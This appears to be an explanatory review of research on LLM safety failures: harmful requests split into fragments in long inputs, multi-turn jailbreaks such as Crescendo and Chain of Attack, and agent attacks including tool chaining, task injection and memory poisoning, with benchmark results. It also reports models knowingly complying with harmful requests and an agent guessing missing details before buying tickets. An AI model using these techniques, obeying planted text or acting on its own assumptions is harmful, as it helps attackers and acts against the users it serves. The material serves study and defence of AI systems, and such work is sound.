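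They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three amounts of surrounding text. In the shortest version, the model saw only the fragments and the instruction. In the other two, the fragments were inserted at random positions in text from old books, bringing the total length to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful goal, counted as unsafe. Responses that gave partial help counted as safe, so the percentages in the table are not refusal rates. The rows for fragments average the results for the three ways of splitting a request.

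| Safe responses | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in one piece, all 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Request in fragments, all 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, fragments | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fragments | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fragments | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, fragments | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fragments | 27% | 5% | 6% |

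On average, splitting the request reduced safe responses more than adding text did. Splitting lowered them by about 45 points in a prompt with no filler, and adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered them by another 13. The two GPT-OSS models were exceptions, because they handled fragments well in a short prompt but lost about half of that protection as the input grew. They would have looked much safer than GPT-4.1 in a short test, but GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to most fragmented requests at 64,000 tokens.

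The exact rates depend on which requests are used. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely to about 69% of 100 fragmented requests from HarmBench, compared with 40% of those from AdvBench. A separate model checked the 300 sets of fragments and found that 161 had at least one fragment that hinted at harm, so the models being tested had some warning in those cases.

### Missing the pieces, missing the harm, or complying anyway

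A model might mishandle a harmful request in a long input because it overlooks the relevant passages, because it finds and combines them without recognising that the result is harmful, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway, as in a self-jailbreak. The remedy depends on the reason, since better search won't make a model safer if it already finds every relevant passage.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested whether models can find harmful text when asked to look for it. They gave three small open models numbered lists of unrelated sentences, mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which sentences were toxic, offensive or hateful. The models missed more harmful sentences as the lists got longer. They also recognised open abuse more consistently than implied abuse, which suggests that models can fail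 to understand a harmful sentence as well as fail to find it.

Models may catch more toxic sentences when shown them one at a time than in long lists partly because they flag too many. In one dataset, Llama-3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences when shown one at a time, but it flagged 37% of all sentences although only 11% were toxic. In lists, the models flagged a more realistic share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences to flag, but not identify which ones.

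Overlooked passages can't explain most of the failures with fragmented requests. A response counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the harmful goal. A model that missed pieces of the request would usually fail to do that, so the judge would label its response safe.

To check this directly, the researchers also split harmless requests in the same way and measured whether the models worked out what the fragments meant. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B did so 95% to 100% of the time but gave safe responses to only 48% of the harmful requests. Gemini 3 Flash was at least 95% accurate at every length. The fragments' position in the text also made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B, although models often overlook information in the middle of a long input.

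The same check casts some doubt on the good results for requests in one piece. When these requests were harmless, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 95% without added text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% rate of safe responses to the harmful versions may therefore include cases where it failed to act on the request.

The researchers sorted GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought using the categories Mao and colleagues developed for self-jailbreaks, to separate cases where the model didn't notice the harm from cases where it noticed and complied anyway. The table covers fragmented requests at 16,000 tokens.

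| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, the model usually combined the fragments and treated the result as an ordinary task. More reasoning greatly reduced these cases, but only halved the number in which the model recognised the harm and gave a warning but still complied. The share of failures in which it knowingly complied therefore rose from about a fifth at low effort to over two fifths at high effort. Mao and colleagues found that models recognised the risk in nearly 80% of their unsafe answers, but those tests showed the models the whole request.

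Ri and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determines its answer, which weakens this evidence. A model could also register harm internally without writing about it.

An experiment on the distance between fragments supports the idea that models fail to recognise the harm. When the fragments were next to each other, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe responses 86% of the time, averaged over inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. This fell to 68% when they were spread across a quarter of the input or all of it. The model probably connects the fragments more easily when they are together. GPT-OSS-20B scored between 72% and 74% in every arrangement, so the effect doesn't hold for all models.

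### Reasoning effort, reminders and shorter inputs

More reasoning helps most when the input is long. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased safe responses to fragmented requests from 72% to 92% without added text, and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. The paper's low-effort average of 27.0% across three lengths doesn't fit these figures, because 72% and 12% alone would make the average at least 28%. The benefit is clear either way, but even at high effort, more than a third of responses to the longest inputs were unsafe.

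A lower-effort measure is to tell the model in advance to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. The researchers tested this instruction on requests split into fragments, and also counted complete refusals of harmless but sensitive questions.

| Model | Safe responses to fragmented requests | Refusal of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
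| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

The large improvements suggest that these models could often recognise the harm but didn't check for it unless prompted. The check added modest overhead for a single question, but this would add up for an agent that repeats it at hundreds of steps.

Safety training forced a worse trade-off between safety and over-refusal in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SafePath raised the model's rate of safe responses to fragmented requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%. With STAR-1, the safe response rate reached only 55%, and the model still refused 36.4% of the harmless prompts.

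*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that shortening a long input by converting it into a compact internal representation can systematically weaken refusals. The proposed reason is that compression preserves the text's meaning but weakens the internal signal that normally triggers a refusal. Correcting the compressed representation restored safety.

Compaction instead produces a written summary, which could help the model recognise a harmful request by bringing scattered fragments together. GPT-OSS-120B was safest when the fragments were together. However, the summary could also omit the one detail that showed the request was harmful.

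## How do attacks over many turns differ from single-turn attacks?

An attacker in a conversation can adjust after every reply, while someone who hides a harmful request in a long document has to write all of it before seeing how the model reacts. Attacks over many turns usually succeed more often than single prompts, but some of that advantage comes from having more tries.

### The formal difference

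Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ is the attacker's message and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all earlier messages and replies. In a single-turn attack, the history is empty and the attacker chooses only q₁. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can choose each qₜ after reading Hₜ₋₁.

To compare the two, let s(q | H) be the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to message q after history H. Let Vₙ(H) be the attacker's best chance of success with n turns left. With no turns left, this is zero. Otherwise,

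Vₙ(H) = max over q of [ s(q | H) + (1 − s(q | H)) × E Vₙ₋₁(H′) ]

where H′ is the history after a harmless reply, and E averages over the harmless replies the model might give. With an empty history, V₁ is the success rate of the best single-turn attack. An attacker with more turns can always stop early, so Vₙ never falls as n grows.

Suppose the conversation history made no difference, and the best prompt worked with probability p each time. Then Vₙ would equal 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same as sending that prompt in n new conversations. With p = 5%, five turns would succeed 22.6% of the time. An attacker can do better in a real conversation because the history can change how the model responds, and because the attacker, who doesn't know in advance which message works best, can learn from the replies.

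Tests differ in which of these advantages they give the attacker.

| | Each message starts a new conversation | Earlier messages and replies remain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes everything in advance | Standard single-turn test | Scripted conversation |
| Attacker reads each reply first | Repeated rewording of one request | Adaptive conversation |

Many attack programs can also rewind the conversation. After a refusal, they may reword the last message, go back to an earlier turn or start again. Going back removes the refusal from the history. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a long record of refusals protects the model, so rewinding would remove that protection.

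### How a conversation leads to harm

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question, then makes a series of requests that each go only slightly beyond what the model has already written. The model tends to continue in the direction its text has taken, which may make it harder for the model to stop. Crescendo, one of the attacks in *MT-JailBench*, works this way.

An attacker can also split a harmful request across several messages, so that no single message contains all of it. This is similar to splitting a request within a long input, which models often fail to recognise, but here the attacker can use the answers so far to decide which piece to ask for next.

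Refusals can also help the attacker, because they may reveal what triggered them. Suppose only one of 64 ways to frame a request works. An attacker guessing blindly would find it within seven tries 11% of the time. If each refusal let the attacker rule out half of the remaining framings, six refusals would leave only the right one, and the seventh try would always succeed. Real refusals are rarely this informative, but an attacker can learn more from even a vague one than from no reply.

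People are good at combining these methods. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. Its dataset has 537 successful jailbreak conversations, with an average of about five prompts each. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using many turns, because the multi-turn attacks were also the ones carried out by people.

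### Conversations with 51 replies

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested much longer conversations. It used three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. One copy of a model played the assistant, and a second copy played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The study used only two opening prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice and the other for dangerous information about building a weapon. A single judge, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

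The study measures conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening prompt is at depth 0 and the first reply is at depth 1, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. The table shows the share of safe replies at these points.

| Model and prompt | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
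| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for the sixth reply come from an experiment that followed every branch of a conversation. The assistant gave two replies to each message, and the simulated user gave two answers to each reply. Repeating this with ten random seeds produced over 20,000 sixth replies for each model and prompt, but only 20 first replies. Even if all 20 were safe, that would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. For the longest conversations, the researchers followed 2,500 unbranched runs for each model and prompt.

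The share of unsafe replies rose from at most 15% at the first reply to at least 56% at the 51st. Extra tries alone would not produce this rise. If each reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, longer conversations would be more likely to contain an unsafe reply somewhere, but the share of unsafe replies would be the same at every point in the conversation.

The decline also slowed. Llama's rate of safe replies to the medical prompt fell from 100% to 43% within five further replies. If conversations had kept failing at that pace and never recovered, only about 0.02% would have been safe at the 51st reply, but 22% were. Either some conversations were much more resistant than others or the model sometimes became safe again. The figures can't be used to tell which, or to measure the hazard, because they include replies that came after a conversation's first failure.

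The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the replies got worse. After a depth of 30 to 40, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation. This suggests the model's behaviour depended on more than the latest message. However, a short request for more detail can look harmless and still serve the original goal.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline. Repetition, the user's text and the model's own concessions accumulate together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The increasingly adversarial conversation around each reply may also have affected the judge. The study used only two prompts and three fairly small models, so it shows that a steep decline can happen, but not how common it is.

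### Three turns with a fixed script

In a scripted test, the attacker can't adapt to the model's replies. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tests eight models on 500 medical scenarios with three user messages each, for 4,000 conversations in total. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication advice. The two follow-ups pursue the same plan in different words, for example by asking what other people take. Every model received the same messages, regardless of its replies.

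GPT-4o judged a reply unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on, such as a drug name or a dose, even if it also contained a warning. Two physicians labelled the replies in 400 of the conversations, and GPT-4o's judgments matched their final labels 94.3% of the time.

Overall, 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe. The last column of the table shows the result expected from three independent tries at the model's first-turn failure rate.

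| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Unsafe at any turn | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 59.1% |
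| All eight models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 60.1% |

Extra tries could explain Grok 4.3's total, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Even a total that extra tries could explain can be misleading. Llama 4 Maverick failed about as many conversations as three independent tries would predict, yet its failure rate rose from 55% to 83% at the second turn. The total stayed close to the prediction because many of the same conversations failed at more than one turn.

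Most shifts from safe to unsafe replies happened at the first follow-up. Among conversations that began safely, 53.7% became unsafe at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that were still safe, only 16.6% became unsafe at the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at the second turn, 495 (about 20%) had a safe reply at the third, although the user already had the unsafe advice by then.

In gradual escalation, the earlier text draws the model towards a harmful answer, whereas in *TAF-MED* it should make the model more careful. A question about what doctors usually prescribe for an abscess is normally harmless, but answering it becomes dangerous when the user has announced a plan to self-treat. The results are consistent with models giving this announcement too little weight, although Jamil and Schmitt did not test the mechanism. Making a model give less weight to the conversation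 history could therefore reduce its vulnerability to escalation but make this problem worse.

The wording of the follow-ups also mattered. When the first reply was safe, the second was unsafe for 79.9% of questions about what other people do and 75.5% of questions framed as educational, but only 21.5% of questions about what to get from a pharmacy. The test never used the follow-ups as opening messages, so it can't show how much of the rise at the second turn came from their wording rather than their position in the conversation.

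### Several turns or several tries?

In August 2025, Yang and colleagues (not the team behind *Beyond a Single Direction*) argued that an attack over several turns is roughly equivalent to several tries at a single-turn attack. If they are right, a five-turn attack may look stronger than a single prompt mostly because it gets five chances. A fair comparison would also give the single-turn attacker five separate prompts and the chance to learn from each refusal.

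Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns and measured how many worked within 1, 5 and 10 attempts. Against a small DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% worked on the first attempt, 66.5% within five and 77.9% within ten. If every script had been equally likely to work on every attempt, the figures for five and ten attempts would have been 78.7% and 95.5%. They were lower because some scripts rarely work however often the attacker repeats them.

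Song and colleagues also compared their conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. But this doesn't answer the objection, because one attempt at a six-turn conversation still gives the model six chances to fail. The comparison also favoured the conversations. The researchers had kept them because they worked against a group of test models, while a different program wrote the single prompts.

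Other researchers have compressed multi-turn attacks into a single prompt. If such a prompt works as well as the original conversation, the attacker doesn't need the model's live replies to carry out the attack, though they may have needed them to discover it. The single prompt still contains a history, but the attacker supplies all of it. Many-shot jailbreaking is an extreme case of this.

*MT-JailBench* shows how much the results of multi-turn attacks depend on the number of tries, though it doesn't compare conversations with single prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges per request. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows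 attack success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Original settings | Fewer tries | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo with the original settings, but Crescendo did better with both changes. Three of the attacks lost over 40% of their successes when they had fewer tries, so much of their apparent effectiveness came from having more tries. Crescendo lost none, but it still had up to ten exchanges, so this result doesn't show that it would work as well with one.

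Another experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need many different plans. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, which writes a list of distinct strategies and works through them, with Crescendo, which uses one strategy with random variation in the messages. After up to 15 runs under the same rules for retrying, the two methods had similar success rates. Most of Crescendo's successes came in the first few runs.

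Some evidence also suggests that attacks succeed more often when they use the model's replies. Crescendo and X-Teaming use the model's last reply when writing each message, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the researchers replaced its method of writing messages with those of other attacks. They suggest that adapting to the replies may explain the difference, but the attacks also differ in the instructions they give the program that writes the messages.

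The researchers then combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, with success rates from 18% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% against a small Mistral model. Plain Crescendo worked better on the other two, both Claude models.

### Scores for current models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks.

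The table lists six of the models. The last column is the calculated number of independent tries at the single-prompt rate that would produce the multi-turn rate. The true number would be higher if some requests are much easier than others.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Equivalent number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
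| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |

For most of these models, five to ten tries would be enough to explain the gap. A multi-turn attack could plausibly run for that many turns, so the figures are compatible with the view that extra turns help mainly by giving the attacker more tries.

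The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is unreliable. All three Amazon models, including Nova 2 Lite, resisted multi-turn attacks much better, even though an attacker who can continue a conversation should do at least as well as one who has to stop after the first message. The two sets of attacks were probably not equally difficult to resist. Conley and Chang used separate sets, and the single prompts included manipulative templates that they chose partly for their high success rates. If the single prompts were unusually strong, or the multi-turn attacks had harder goals, the measured gap for the other models is too small. A different choice of attacks could also make it too large.

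It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. Conley and Chang describe a multi-turn attack as one attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but they also count about 4.8 attacks per conversation and record success for individual attacker messages and responses. Extra tries could explain much of the gap if an attack contains several exchanges, but none of it if an attack is a single exchange within a longer conversation, because trying more often doesn't raise the success rate of each try.

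The two versions of Grok allow a cleaner comparison because both faced the same attacks. Turning reasoning on reduced the multi-turn success rate by 45 points but the single-prompt rate by only 10. Reasoning may help a model notice where a conversation is heading, though this is one model and the study did not examine its reasoning. Cisco, which sells external protections for models, argues that protection has to come from outside the model. The test does support the narrower point that a low single-turn score doesn't prove a model is safe in conversation.

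Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for 54 models, testing their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Each score is the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards within one attempt. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. These scores combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't measure how much the extra turns helped.

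Gray Swan's public competitions count each user message as an attempt, so their success rates can't be compared directly with Cisco's. In a competition from November 16 to 27, the rate of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attack that gets a harmful answer only on its tenth message would have a 10% success rate by this measure, but 100% if the whole conversation were one attempt. If messages were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 messages would be 5.8% at the lowest rate and 91% at the highest.

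Measuring attacks by cost avoids having to define what counts as one attempt, because an attacker can spend the same budget on one long conversation or many short ones, whichever works better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

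### How much the history adds

Extra tries probably explain a large part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates, especially for attacks that restart often, but they can't explain all of it. In both *TAF-MED* and the study by Salmani and Lewis, the failure rate of individual replies rose after the first turn, which would not happen if each turn were just another independent try at the same request. Either the accumulated history or a better choice of message could have caused the rise.

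None of these studies separates those two possibilities, so there is no reliable figure for the effect of history alone. The direct test would be to send a late message from a successful attack many times with its real history and equally often in a new conversation. Any difference would come from the history. Chain of Attack already makes a similar comparison to decide its next step, checking whether the reply is closer to the harmful goal than the model's reply to the same message without the history. However, *MT-JailBench* doesn't report those scores among its results.

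This test would be hard to interpret for messages that rely on earlier turns. "Continue with the next step" means nothing in a new conversation, so if the model didn't give a harmful answer, that wouldn't show it had become safer. The researchers would have to rewrite the message to include the missing information, and the new version might be easier to recognise as harmful.

A company can limit extra tries by suspending accounts after repeated refusals, but this does little against an attacker who needs only one conversation and never triggers a refusal. Stopping that attacker requires a safeguard that follows the whole conversation, and such safeguards have had mixed success so far. When Zhang and colleagues tested one against their combined attack, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama-3-70B and 81% on GPT-4o, only a few points lower than without the safeguard.

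## How are agents led into harm through steps that each look harmless?

A safeguard that monitors a whole chatbot conversation will at least process the harmful text, because the harm lies in the text itself. But an agent's actions can combine to cause harm even when every message and command is routine.

Suppose a company's agent has access to customer records. A user asks it to look up last month's complaints, and the results include customers' names and phone numbers. The user then asks it to save the results in a project folder, and later asks for a link so that an outside designer can open the folder. Each request is normal office work, but together they let the designer see the customers' names and phone numbers. The user may have planned this, or may have forgotten what was in the folder.

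The command that creates a link to a shared folder is the same whether the folder contains phone numbers or draft logos, so a filter that checks only that command must treat both cases alike. If one such link in a hundred exposes private data, the filter must either allow it or block 99 harmless links too. Checking only for links also fails when the steps come in a different order. If the user shares the folder while it is still empty, an ordinary save later exposes the data.

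In symbols, let sₜ be the state of the files, accounts and permissions after action aₜ. Then

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and whether the run has done harm depends on the final state sₙ, which depends on every action from a₁ to aₙ. Mosaic prompts work in a similar way, except that there the user assembles the pieces, while here the agent does it by acting.

### When the user states the harmful goal

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early test of malicious agent use, states the harmful goal openly. It has 110 tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment, and each task requires two to eight different tools. Variants that leave out details or name the first tool to call bring the total to 440.

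The tools are synthetic, so they return prepared results and change nothing in the real world. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone who makes fake passports and order one by email. A search tool returns invented websites. A grading program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. An AI judge decides only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The score therefore measures both whether the agent refused and how much of the harmful work it completed.

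Leading models of 2024 carried out many of these tasks without a jailbreak. A simple jailbreak template for chatbots needed only minor changes to work on agents, and the jailbroken agents could still do the tasks competently. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that safety training might not fully carry over from chat to agents. But each request contains all the information an agent needs to refuse, so the test can't show whether an agent would recognise a goal that nobody states.

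### Splitting the goal

Newer benchmarks test attacks that hide the malicious goal from the agent. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *AgentLAB*, which has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including an online shop and an office workspace. They checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the malicious tasks when they were stated openly. In each test, one AI model plans the attack, a second carries it out and adapts to what the agent does, and a third decides whether it has succeeded.

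Two of the five attacks come from the user. In tool chaining, the user breaks a malicious task into tool calls that each look harmless, then leads the agent through them. In intent hijacking, the user tries to persuade the agent to do the whole task, for example with a cover story.

In the other three, a third party plants text in material the agent reads. Task injection adds a malicious task to the user's own, with connecting steps that make it look like part of the job. Objective drift changes the agent's aim through repeated nudges. For example, product descriptions could lead a shopping agent to favour a certain brand even though the user asked for low prices. Memory poisoning plants false notes about the user's preferences in the agent's long-term memory, and those notes influence a later task.

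The table shows attack success rates for four of the six models tested.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chaining | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Intent hijacking | 74.0% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Objective drift | 79.2% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 79.9% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 63.3% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
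| Average | 78.1% | 60.2% | 53.7% | 28.9% |

The paper gives an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five rates average 60.2%.

Tool chaining worked best against every model. The GPT-5.1 result is the most informative because it had refused the malicious tasks when given them whole. This is good evidence that splitting a task can hide its goal from a model that would otherwise refuse, although the attacker could also reword each message after seeing the agent's response.

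Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *LPS-BENCH*, a benchmark of 570 cases with simulated tools that covers nine types of risk. In one type, the user divides a harmful goal into subtasks that look safe. The agent passes only if it detects the malicious intent and refuses or stops before doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 98.5% of these cases, GPT-5.1 passed 77.9%, and the average for 13 models was 33.8%.

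Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 1.5% of the time on the split goals in LPS-Bench and 73.3% of the time on those in AgentLAB. A likely reason for the gap is that LPS-Bench fixes the user's instructions in advance, while the attacker in AgentLAB has up to 20 turns and can adapt at each one. The tasks and judges also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adapting alone. Still, a good score on one test of split goals doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

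In a third benchmark, splitting up the harmful goal made little difference on average. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases for agents that edit files and run commands. In a typical case, the agent finds an unfinished file and a failing check, and it can complete the job only by adding something harmful. Some cases state the harmful goal directly, and others divide it into routine subtasks. Averaged over 22 combinations of model and agent software, direct requests succeeded 66.6% of the time and split requests 70.3%.

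Most of the models in this test were open models, and many refused so few direct requests that splitting could hardly help the attacker. Splitting sometimes helped more when direct requests succeeded less often. For Qwen3-32B running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, direct requests succeeded 40.2% of the time and split requests 68.0%. The direct and split requests cover different cases, so small differences between their success rates mean little.

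The software framework around the model often affected attack success more than how the user phrased the goal. Attacks on Kimi-K2 succeeded 24.6% of the time in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. Feng and colleagues attribute such differences to the frameworks' instructions, tools and permissions. A low rate doesn't always mean the model is safe, because a model that works badly with a framework may fail to complete the harmful task.

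### Text planted along the way

In AgentLAB, most models resisted planted text better than harmful requests split into harmless-looking steps. This fits the earlier finding that models follow clear rules more reliably than they judge harm. An agent can learn to ignore instructions that come from a web page, but that rule doesn't help against tool chaining, where every instruction comes from the user.

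Memory poisoning was the exception for the newest models, succeeding more often than task injection against GPT-5.1, Gemini and Claude. One plausible explanation is that when the agent later uses a planted note, the note looks like the agent's own record of what the user wants rather than text from a stranger's email.

Jiang and colleagues also tested existing defences, with mixed results. A small classifier that checks tool results for malicious instructions reduced the success rate of task injection against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, and of objective drift from 79.2% to 13.3%. It was less effective against memory poisoning, which still succeeded 31.6% of the time. They concluded that defences against single-step attacks are hard to adapt to long ones, but their results only partly support this.

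Tool chaining was harder to stop. With Llama Guard checking the prompts, it still succeeded between 46.7% and 66.5% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a safety reminder to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions reduced the success rate of intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but that of tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Such a reminder is less useful when each request looks harmless. These figures count only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the defences would interrupt harmless work.

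Separate classifiers had similar trouble with AgentHazard. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.1% of cases as unsafe when it read only the first step, and still only 27.0% when it read all the steps together. The classifiers saw the task descriptions but not the agent's actions, so a monitor that also reads the actions might do better.

### When the instructions are unclear

LPS-Bench also tests whether agents plan safely for users with no bad intentions. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the card used last time. The agent finds several accounts and three saved cards, but no information on who the product leads are. A safe agent would ask before booking. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that instead chose its own list of attendees and completed the purchase.

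The table shows how often five of the models behaved safely. It leaves out runs that ended in a technical failure before the agent did anything unsafe.

| Model | Split harmful goals | All five adversarial risks | False assumptions | All four benign risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 5.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 82.2% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.2% | 66.1% | 16.2% | 55.4% |
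| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 31.4% | 14.7% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 27.2% |

False assumptions were the hardest category, with an average of 7.4% across all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at resisting malicious users but rarely asked ordinary users for missing details, so training a model to be suspicious evidently doesn't teach it when to ask questions.

The AI judge seems reliable. Two people independently reviewed 216 runs and agreed on 210, and the judge matched them on 202 of those. However, it applied strict criteria, so an agent could fail for guessing a detail that some users would have been happy to leave to it. Small samples also gave very different results from the main test. When the researchers reran ten cases of each of four risk types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in 60% of the false-assumption cases, compared with 5.9% in the main test, and in 20%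 of the prompt-injection cases, compared with 94.0%.

### Long tasks fail often, but is it because they are long?

These benchmarks show that agents often fail on tasks with several steps. None of them isolates the effect of length.

| Benchmark | How the harm enters | Length | Comparison by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The user states it openly | 2 to 8 different tools | None |
| AgentLAB | The user hides it, or a third party plants it | At most 5 to 20 attack turns, depending on the attack | Same type of attack with different turn limits |
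| AgentHazard | Usually hidden in ordinary computer work | 1,296 of 2,653 cases have four or more steps | Same runs judged after each step |
| LPS-Bench | The user hides or plants it, or gives unclear instructions | Several stages, with no fixed number | None in the main results |

In AgentLAB, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more turns. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. Success would rise with the turn limit even if the agent were equally careful throughout, because extra turns never hurt the attacker and some attacks need many turns to finish. Tool chaining against Qwen-3 took an average of 8.5 turns to succeed, compared with 4.6 for intent hijacking, presumably because the attacker had to obtain each tool call separately.

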